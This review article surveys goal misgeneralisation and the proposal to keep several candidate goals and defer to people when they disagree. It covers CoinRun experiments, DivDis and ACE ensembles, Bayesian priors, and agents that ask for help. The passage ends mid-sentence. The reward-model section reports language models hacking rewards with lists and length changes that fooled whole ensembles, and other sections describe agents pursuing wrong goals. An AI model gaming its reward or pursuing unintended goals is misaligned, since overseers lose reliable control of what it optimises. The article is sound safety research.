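# Maintaining Uncertainty About the Intended Goal as a Defence Against Goal Misgeneralisation

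## The proposal and the failure it addresses

A machine-learning system learns from a limited set of examples or rewards, and several different goals can fit that set equally well. The system may therefore pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, and the difference may stay hidden until circumstances change. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In one paragraph of a 2022 paper about it, they proposed maintaining uncertainty about the intended goal as a defence. The system would keep several goals that fit its training instead of settling on one, and let a person decide wherever those goals would lead to different actions.

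### Goal misgeneralisation

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right through a level, dodging enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to play well, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

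"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in all of those training levels. Both are candidate goals, meaning goals that fit the training data about as well as the intended one. "Go to the wall" is another. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which is evidence that it had learned "go right". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so two components of the same agent had learned different wrong goals.

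The DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure for any learning system, with or without rewards. It occurs when a system in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as doing the corresponding task well without any tuning. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally, let alone to have a desire. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither of the 2022 papers formally sets a threshold for how low the reward must fall.

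A wrong reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Those systems did what the feedback rewarded. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, as intended. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores highly if the reward is wrong and poorly if the agent has misgeneralised. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that one system can have both faults. Real cases can also be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, and Shah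 and colleagues could not settle whether this was misgeneralisation, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred the harmful answer.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from plain incompetence, and one DeepMind agent shows both failures. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gets a positive reward for visiting the right next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it receives its past reward as an input. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it failed through incompetence, getting stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere, the agent still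 got past the obstacles capably, but it followed the anti-expert and collected repeated negative rewards. It ended up with a much lower total than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The anti-expert case matters for what follows because the agent kept following the anti-expert even though the penalty was among its inputs. The researchers wanted it to follow the anti-expert at first, detect the penalty, and then explore to find the right order.

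When several goals fit a system's training, the one it learns is partly predictable but need not be the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 unfamiliar pairs of objects. These agents tended to favour shape over colour, and goals learned in an early stage of training persisted after a later stage had trained them on something else. So far, designers have only rough regularities like these for predicting which goal a system will learn from ambiguous training.

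### What the 2022 paper proposed

Under the heading "Maintaining uncertainty", Shah and colleagues observe that the intended and unintended functions perform similarly on the training data. They propose to "represent all of the functions that behave well on the training data" and to defer to humans when those functions disagree. They mention two ways to represent the functions, Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to many settings of one network, and ensembles, which are several models trained for the same task. They liken the idea to earlier work on machines that learn a reward from people and stay unsure of it.

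The same short passage lists three drawbacks. Representing many functions takes computation. If the system acts only when all the functions agree, it may be too cautious. If it instead averages over them by probability, its behaviour may depend heavily on the prior, the probabilities that someone chose before there was any data. The paper's experiments on remedies concern more varied training data, so they do not test this proposal.

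DeepMind gave the idea little prominence when it announced the paper. Its blog post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), names only interpretability (examining a model's internal computation) and recursive evaluation (using models to help evaluate other models), and refers readers to the paper for the rest. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists goal uncertainty as an "experimental" measure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan. They write that robust training and monitoring benefit from models that maintain uncertainty and "may even require" them. The plan uses uncertainty to help pick which situations to add to training and which outputs a stronger monitor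 should check, a narrower use than holding every goal that fits.

### A worked example: booking flights

An appendix to the 2022 paper has an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1 if so, 0 if not):

$$\text{score} = \theta_{\text{cost}}\cdot\text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\cdot\text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}}\cdot\text{night}$$

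Alice's real weights, the intended goal, are (−1, −5, −3). She dislikes cost, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights. The unintended goal has weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive flights at night. The training data consist of two lists of three flights each. The table gives the scores for both lists and for an illustrative test list that is not in the paper.

| List | Flight | Intended goal | Unintended goal |
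|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| | one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| | one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | non-stop, night, cost 8 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| | one stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| | one stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| Invented test | non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| | non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

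In each training list, the same flight ranks first under both goals. On the test list, the cheap day flight ranks first under the intended goal and the expensive night flight ranks first under the unintended one. An assistant that had settled on the weights (1, −5, 2) would book the night flight without asking Alice. If it had kept both sets of weights, it would find that a different flight ranks first under each and ask her.

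The reason for the ambiguity is easy to find. In each training list Alice's choice is the only non-stop flight, so a strong dislike of stops explains it whatever she thinks of price or darkness. The paper writes her choices as four inequalities, and these reduce to one:

$$\theta_{\text{stops}} \le \min(3\theta_{\text{cost}},\ \theta_{\text{night}} - |\theta_{\text{cost}}|)$$

A whole region of weights satisfies this, including some very odd ones. The weights (1, 0.5, 2) mildly favour stops and still reproduce both of Alice's choices. If the assistant is then offered two day flights at cost 4, one non-stop and one with a stop, the intended and unintended goals both pick the non-stop flight, but (1, 0.5, 2) scores it 4 against 4.5 for the other. An assistant that kept every goal consistent with Alice's choices, and acted only when all of them agreed, would have to ask her a question whose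 answer seems obvious. Shah and colleagues concede this excess of caution. A prior that gives little probability to a liking for stops would avoid the question, but the assistant would then be relying on the prior rather than the data to discount such goals. If Alice always takes her best flight, her choices do not change the prior odds between (−1, −5, −3) and (1, −5, 2).

### Removing the ambiguity in training

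An obvious alternative is to add training cases that separate the goals. One list that included a cheap non-stop day flight would have separated them for Alice. This remedy works well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere.

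Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can leave a wrong goal in place if that goal lowers reward on few enough levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short on the right one. Suppose a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and total reward per level runs from 0 to 1. A policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level then loses at most α on average. If training stops within a margin ε of the best average, it can end with this policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

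Their alternative works with regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ. An adversary program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce its worst-case regret. A mouse that runs to the corner of a maze while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret in that maze, so the adversary supplies more mazes like it. In idealised form, this guarantees a policy within ε of the best under any shift inside the given space of levels.

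In practice the gain was large but uneven. In Cheese in the Corner, a maze game of this sort, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones, while every regret-based method still worked at 1% and some worked at lower shares. In Keys and Chests, a harder game in which the agent collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

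All of this depends on having some cases that distinguish the two goals. If no training levels do, the adversary has nothing to amplify, unless it can edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can include such levels once someone or something identifies them, and that the reward in them is reliable. They write that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment fits both goals, and they point to work on agents that ask for help. This can happen in ordinary settings. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" always called for the same action. To separate the two goals in training, a designer would have had to think of a pandemic, and of every other background fact that had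 so far stayed constant.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a formal result. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies in every training distribution. If the goals also diverge badly somewhere outside training, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may return an agent that misgeneralises. This is because an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the right goal in training, so the method may return it, and it will fail where the goals diverge. In their example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts, all of them accurate. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" require different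 answers only on code too subtle for the engineer to judge correctly.

The result shows that such agents can appear but not how often, and it does not apply to methods that favour some training-optimal agents over others. Maintaining uncertainty is one such method. An agent that defers outside the training situations scores as well in training as one that has settled on a single goal, so correct feedback alone will not select it, and designers have to build the uncertainty in.

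### Three conditions

This helps only if the intended goal is among those the system keeps, the system notices the disagreement before causing harm, and its response is safe and practical.

Agreement among the candidate goals is reassuring only if the intended goal is one of them, and the flight assistant shows how this condition can fail. If Alice also cares about legroom, no weighting of the assistant's three features (cost, stops and night) can express that. Every goal the assistant keeps may then favour the same cramped flight, in which case it will not ask her anything.

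In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a small simulated world earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was still clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" called for the same improvement. Once it was skilled enough to run down the stock, the two goals required different behaviour, and it cleared the trees. In a version where trees could not return from zero, the agent never recovered, so noticing the conflict would have been useful only while some trees still stood.

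Asking for clarification works only if a person is available and able to answer, the wait does no damage, and the questions are few enough to tolerate. A system that asks questions also hasn't necessarily understood its uncertainty. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before computing a sum. It then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values.

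## How a system can keep several candidate goals

The first condition has to hold before the other two matter, because a system cannot ask about a goal it never kept. The simplest way to keep several goals is to train an ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same kind trained from different random starting points. Designers treat disagreement among the networks as a sign that the data allow more than one interpretation. Most experiments on this use image classifiers, which can fit their training pictures by using the wrong cue, just as the CoinRun agent could earn its reward by moving right.

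### Why copies of one network agree

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, and all the networks in an ensemble share this tendency. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates the effect on artificial data. In one data set, one input predicted the class imperfectly by a simple linear rule, while other inputs predicted it better through a more complicated pattern. Every network relied on the simple input alone, so they all misclassified the same cases and combining them did not help. In another data set, several features were equally simple. Networks with different starting points learned different features, and combining them improved accuracy.

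An ordinary ensemble may therefore hold several goals if they are about equally easy to learn. If the wrong goal is clearly the easiest, the ensemble is likely to hold several copies of it.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) compared an ensemble of two networks with their own method, DivDis, on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. They removed every labelled training picture in which bird and background conflict, so that the background alone predicted the label perfectly. Each method was then scored by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The ensemble reached 34.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Using a few labels from the new setting, where bird and background can conflict, to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither network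 had learned to go by the bird. DivDis reached 82.4%.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

DivDis trains its classifiers to differ. Lee and colleagues start from the set of all functions whose error L on the training distribution p is at most some small ε:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_{p}(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

This is in effect the set that Shah and colleagues wanted a system to represent, but it is far too large to store. To shrink it, Lee and colleagues collect unlabelled examples from the new setting, which they call target data, and treat any two functions that give the same answer on every target example as one.

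Their running example is a classifier that learns from cows on grass and camels on sand. It could go by the animal or by the background. The target data include cows on sand and camels on grass, but nobody has labelled them. DivDis trains one shared network with several "heads", small output layers that each make their own prediction, and minimises the following loss over all heads i and j:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i E_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i$$

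The first term is the usual classification error on the labelled data, so every head has to fit them. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of answers on the target data close to an expected mix, so that no head calls everything a cow. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other:

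$$I_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\, p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here D_KL measures how far the joint distribution of the two predictions is from what it would be if they were independent.

The penalty on mutual information pushes the second head towards a different feature, whereas a plain reward for disagreement would favour a head that always gives the opposite answer to the first. Suppose the target pictures divide equally among the four combinations of animal and background, and the first head classifies by background. If the second head does too, the heads agree on every picture and their mutual information is one bit. If it always gives the opposite answer, they disagree on every picture, but their mutual information is still one bit because each prediction can be inferred from the other. If it classifies by animal, the heads agree on half the pictures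 and their mutual information is zero.

In the second stage, DivDis ranks the target pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the few at the top, and DivDis keeps the head that predicts those labels most accurately. In the cow example, one label for a cow in the desert could be enough to choose the head. Lee and colleagues also show how to choose a head without target labels. They tested this on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck. Heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head using a single training picture.

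On altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA (portraits of celebrities) in which the wrong cue predicted every training label, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. It needs so few because it uses them only to choose between two finished classifiers. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual. DivDis also needs unlabelled data from the new setting, collected in advance, which is a more serious requirement. The scheduling assistant that learned Alice's habits before the pandemic would have had no such data.

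### Later tests of forced disagreement

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, pointed out that if the first stage misses the right hypothesis, no choice in the second stage can recover it. They therefore assumed a perfect choice and tested only whether the first stage had found the right hypothesis. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree*. D-BAT trains models one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with the earlier ones on as many unlabelled examples as possible.

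Both methods depended heavily on how often the right and wrong cues agreed in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when they agreed on half of the examples, and D-BAT when they never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A designer without labels will often not know this rate. Replacing the best network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to another 20 points, and the best choice differed between data sets.

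Benoit and colleagues also saw no meaningful gain from keeping more than two hypotheses, and on one set of household-object pictures DivDis fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five. They prove that for n test cases there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses of which any two agree on at most half the cases and none is right on more than half. For example, if two test pictures both show cows, any two of the answers "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel" agree on at most one picture, and none gets both right. The learning method therefore has to favour sensible hypotheses as well as diverse ones.

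A high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how well a method will do on any other task. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods' scores on different benchmarks of this kind. Scores on Waterbirds are only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and are negatively correlated with scores on NICO++.

More recently, in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept several versions of a classifier while it adapted to unlabelled pictures in use. As in the earlier work, versions that adapted independently tended to converge. When the method also pushed the versions to differ, it beat the best previous methods by roughly 1 to 4%, a smaller gain than in the earlier work.

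### ACE and the CoinRun result

In *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from classifiers to an agent's goal. Most of them worked at or with Aligned AI, and they used the company's proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They trained an agent in levels with the coin at the far right. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It saved images, without reward information, from the first 50 time steps of each level. From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to "get the coin" and "go right".

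The researchers used the pair of rewards in two ways. One agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person would look at two pictures, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and say which showed the intended goal, giving one bit of information. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 time steps in the new levels. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

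| Agent | What it had from the new levels | Levels where it reached the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rightward policy | nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | nothing | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of two candidate rewards | unlabelled images | 65.42% |
| ACE, one reward chosen | unlabelled images and one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

A simple policy of running right often hits the coin by accident, so it is the appropriate baseline. The standard agent beat this baseline by 3.63 points, and the better ACE agent beat it by 16.20. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

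This is the most direct evidence that a system can keep the intended goal alongside a wrong one and then act on the intended one, but the result is narrow. The ACE agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers also knew in advance which two goals could be confused in the game, and two candidates were enough. The algorithm would need more candidates in a task with ten plausible goals, and Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from adding hypotheses to similar methods. Like DivDis, ACE depends on unlabelled data from the new setting, which is a weaker requirement than the correct rewards needed for the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

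No independent group appears to have replicated the CoinRun numbers, but the algorithm is no longer entirely secret. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a loss function for it, marked "patent pending", and tested it on image and text classifiers. The designer sets a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should differ. In each round, ACE finds the examples on which the heads already differ most, up to that share, and trains the heads to differ more confidently only on those examples. Across six data sets, ACE beat DivDis and D-BAT when the assumed minimum was close to the true share without exceeding it. It did poorly when the designer assumed 50% and the true share was lower. The researchers can estimate the share from the loss on held-out data, but they chose their cut-off knowing the right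 answers. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

### Bayes' rule and the prior

Bayesian methods keep every candidate goal in principle and give each a probability. For a goal g and data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(g \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(D \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

P(g) is the prior, and P(D | g) is the probability of the data if g is the real goal. Dividing the posterior of one goal by that of another cancels the sum:

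$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid g_1)}{P(D \mid g_2)} \cdot \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

If both goals fit the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the prior ratio does not change. Suppose the prior gives "go right" 99% and "get the coin" 1%. After a million levels with the coin at the right-hand wall, the odds are still 99 to 1 for the wrong goal, and more data of the same kind cannot correct them. Now suppose one level has the coin elsewhere, and the observed reward has probability 0.99 under "get the coin" and 0.01 under "go right". The odds become even, and a second such level makes them 99 to 1 for the coin. A goal with a prior of zero, like legroom in the flight assistant, stays at zero whatever the data.

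A vague prior is not a safe default either. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues computed the posterior of Bayesian neural networks unusually accurately and found that these networks could perform worse under distribution shift than ordinarily trained ones (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, 2021). They trace this to cases where some inputs depend linearly on others, so that the data fail to narrow the posterior. For instance, if two inputs are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. If the inputs later differ in use, that arbitrary difference in weights affects the predictions. They propose better priors as the remedy, so the designer must again supply information that the data lack.

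### Uncertainty in reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual Bradley-Terry model converts a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In an ensemble of reward models, the spread of the models' scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. This spread can be misleading because adding a constant to all of one model's scores does not change the choices it predicts, so two models can give different scores yet agree about every pair of answers. Developers therefore add a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

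The Laplace approximation needs only one model. It takes the language model's internal description of an answer, a list of numbers z, and scores it as a weighted sum. The weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, and the method approximates their posterior by another Gaussian around the best fit. In a common simplified form, the uncertainty of a reward is:

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

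The sum runs over the training comparisons, where z⁺ represents the preferred answer and z⁻ the other. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in the direction in which its two answers differ. If no pair of answers differs in a given direction, the uncertainty in that direction stays at its prior value, as Bayes' rule requires. The method cannot measure uncertainty about anything that z leaves out.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such methods across several data sets and model sizes. The Laplace method led in most settings but lost to an ensemble of small heads on one data set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the starting model fixed did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities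 and actual frequencies, was similar across methods in the two models they examined closely, with an average error below 0.1. They tested the methods on fixed sets of answers and did not train a language model against the rewards.

A language model trained against a reward model can find and exploit the reward model's errors, a failure called reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied by only about one percentage point, but when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is noise. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards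 Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that even ten reward models trained with identical settings and data gave widely varying scores to a single answer. So a spread in scores need not mean that the models have learned different goals.

Ensembles helped. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the summaries picked by a single reward model above those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 90% for one with five separate runs. But some hacks received high rewards from every member of an ensemble. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the answers contained one. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to omit numbers.

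Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Training the language model moves its answers far from that data, where all members can make the same mistake. Deferring when members disagree would not have stopped these hacks, because the members did not disagree about them.

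*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) adapts the several heads of DivDis to reward models. It uses a few labelled examples from the new setting to shift weight towards the heads that fit them best, without retraining. This corrects an error only if at least one head does not make it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) instead use a prior that favours rewards made up of a few factors, to suppress accidental cues such as length. They report substantially less reward hacking. But the prior favours having few factors regardless of which ones they are, so length can remain among them if it explains many of people's choices.

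## Noticing that the goal is ambiguous and asking for help

A system that keeps several candidate goals must also notice, before it acts, when the best action depends on which goal is correct. This is easy in principle, because the system can compare the best action under each goal, but in practice it may have to ask many questions, and a trained network may contain no sign that its goal is ambiguous.

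### A learner that never guesses

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that may answer "I don't know" but must not answer wrongly. Their simplest algorithm starts with a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true. When all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer for a new case, it gives that answer. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", receives the correct answer, and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else. Shah and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2022, with goals in place of hypotheses.

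Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. If there are 1,000 deterministic hypotheses and the answers contain no noise, the learner makes no errors but may ask up to 999 questions. A learner that always follows the majority asks no questions and makes at most 9 errors if someone corrects each one, because each corrected error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even one error greatly reduces the number of questions a learner needs to ask. With 1,000 hypotheses, their learner asks only if at least 32 of them (roughly the square root of 1,000) disagree with the majority. Each question eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 31 questions before its first error. If it follows the majority without asking and is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses survive,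 and it can finish without guessing in at most 30 more questions. Adjusting the threshold along the way brings the total down to about 45.

| Errors allowed | Most questions needed for 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 |

Asking fewer questions is worthwhile only if the resulting errors are tolerable. Suppose that one of 1,000 buttons is dangerous, and under each hypothesis a different button is the dangerous one. A learner that never guesses may have to ask about 999 of them. A learner that assumes every button is safe errs only once, but it does so by pressing the dangerous button.

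The number of questions depends on more than the number of candidates. Li and colleagues show that a learner can identify a weighted sum of d features with at most d questions, although infinitely many weightings are possible. If Alice could give an exact score to any flight, the flight assistant would need at most three answers to find her three weights. It would ask only about flights whose features are not a weighted sum of those of earlier flights. Noisy answers make this much harder, and the best upper limit Li and colleagues give on the number of questions then grows roughly with the cube of d.

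All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, the limit on questions still holds, but the learner's own answers may be wrong. The learner discovers the problem only if it runs out of hypotheses. Once a single hypothesis remains, no other can disagree with it, so the learner never asks again and keeps any error in that hypothesis.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help in time. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second, which stood in for a human expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the next action for it. They ran each experiment on 1,000 level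 seeds and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

The researchers began with five signals taken from the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. The first two were the probabilities of the most likely action and of the action the agent took. The next two were the raw network scores behind those probabilities, and the fifth was entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The researchers used the training levels to set the thresholds for asking for help. For example, an agent might ask when its top probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

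The agent did better with each of the five signals than it did without help, and the signals worked about equally well. But it mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. It became uncertain only after pursuing the wrong goal to the end. This delay does little harm in CoinRun, because the expert can turn back for the coin, but asking that late would not help the tree-chopping agent.

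Next, the researchers tried an anomaly detector, a network that learns what normal inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It did slightly better than the action signals when given the raw images, and clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of them. But a much simpler method, requesting help at random with a fixed probability at each step, beat all five action signals and roughly matched the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because many of them come early in the level. Requests from the detector using the internal representation also came throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

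To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two further policies on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Training on the test levels would be impossible in most real uses, but it shows what information is available. Both policies far outperformed every other method. The policy that received the raw image handed control to the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's internal representation did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often lay.

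Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a policy might rely on ledges even if it could also detect the coin. But the policy that saw raw images used the coin even though the same ledges were available, which favours their explanation. In training, the agent could earn every reward without distinguishing the coin from the wall beside it. If its internal state omits the coin, no uncertainty measure computed from that state can react to the coin's new position.

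The agent in this experiment had one policy and no set of candidate goals, so the experiment is not a full test of the 2022 proposal. Uncertainty about whether to jump is not the same as having candidate goals that differ on whether the coin matters. The ACE algorithm did produce a separate "get the coin" reward, but it used images from the new levels to do so.

A 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, described in Plaut's research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, did include an ensemble. In this experiment, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Neither the ensemble nor the anomaly detectors beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The best method was again to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which in effect calls for help when a level is taking too long. Plaut points out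 that this works only because running to the wall is harmless; the delay would matter if pursuing the wrong goal did damage.

The lack of a reliable signal extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent decides at each step whether to act or hand control to an expert. It covers grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent cannot practise with the expert beforehand, and each step under expert control reduces its score. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained directly on the test conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to the simple kinds of policy the methods considered, which leaves room for improvement.

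More recent work looks for ambiguity in the teaching itself, before the system acts. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns from demonstrations to carry a mug of coffee. The person teaching it may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot uses an earlier method by Merker and others to detect neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. It then discards what it had inferred about those features and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in them, telling the person which features to attend to.

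In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, both the revised prior and the explanations improved the learned reward. However, the robot can ask only about features on its initial list. The simulated teachers also ignored some features entirely, which is a different problem from having two features that always occur together, like the coin and the wall.

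### A guarantee and its assumptions

Under suitable assumptions, an agent can ask less and less often while remaining almost as safe as the person it asks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step t their agent meets a situation x and either takes an action y or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The mentor always follows the same policy m. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, so the agent's regret after T steps is the mentor's probability minus its own:

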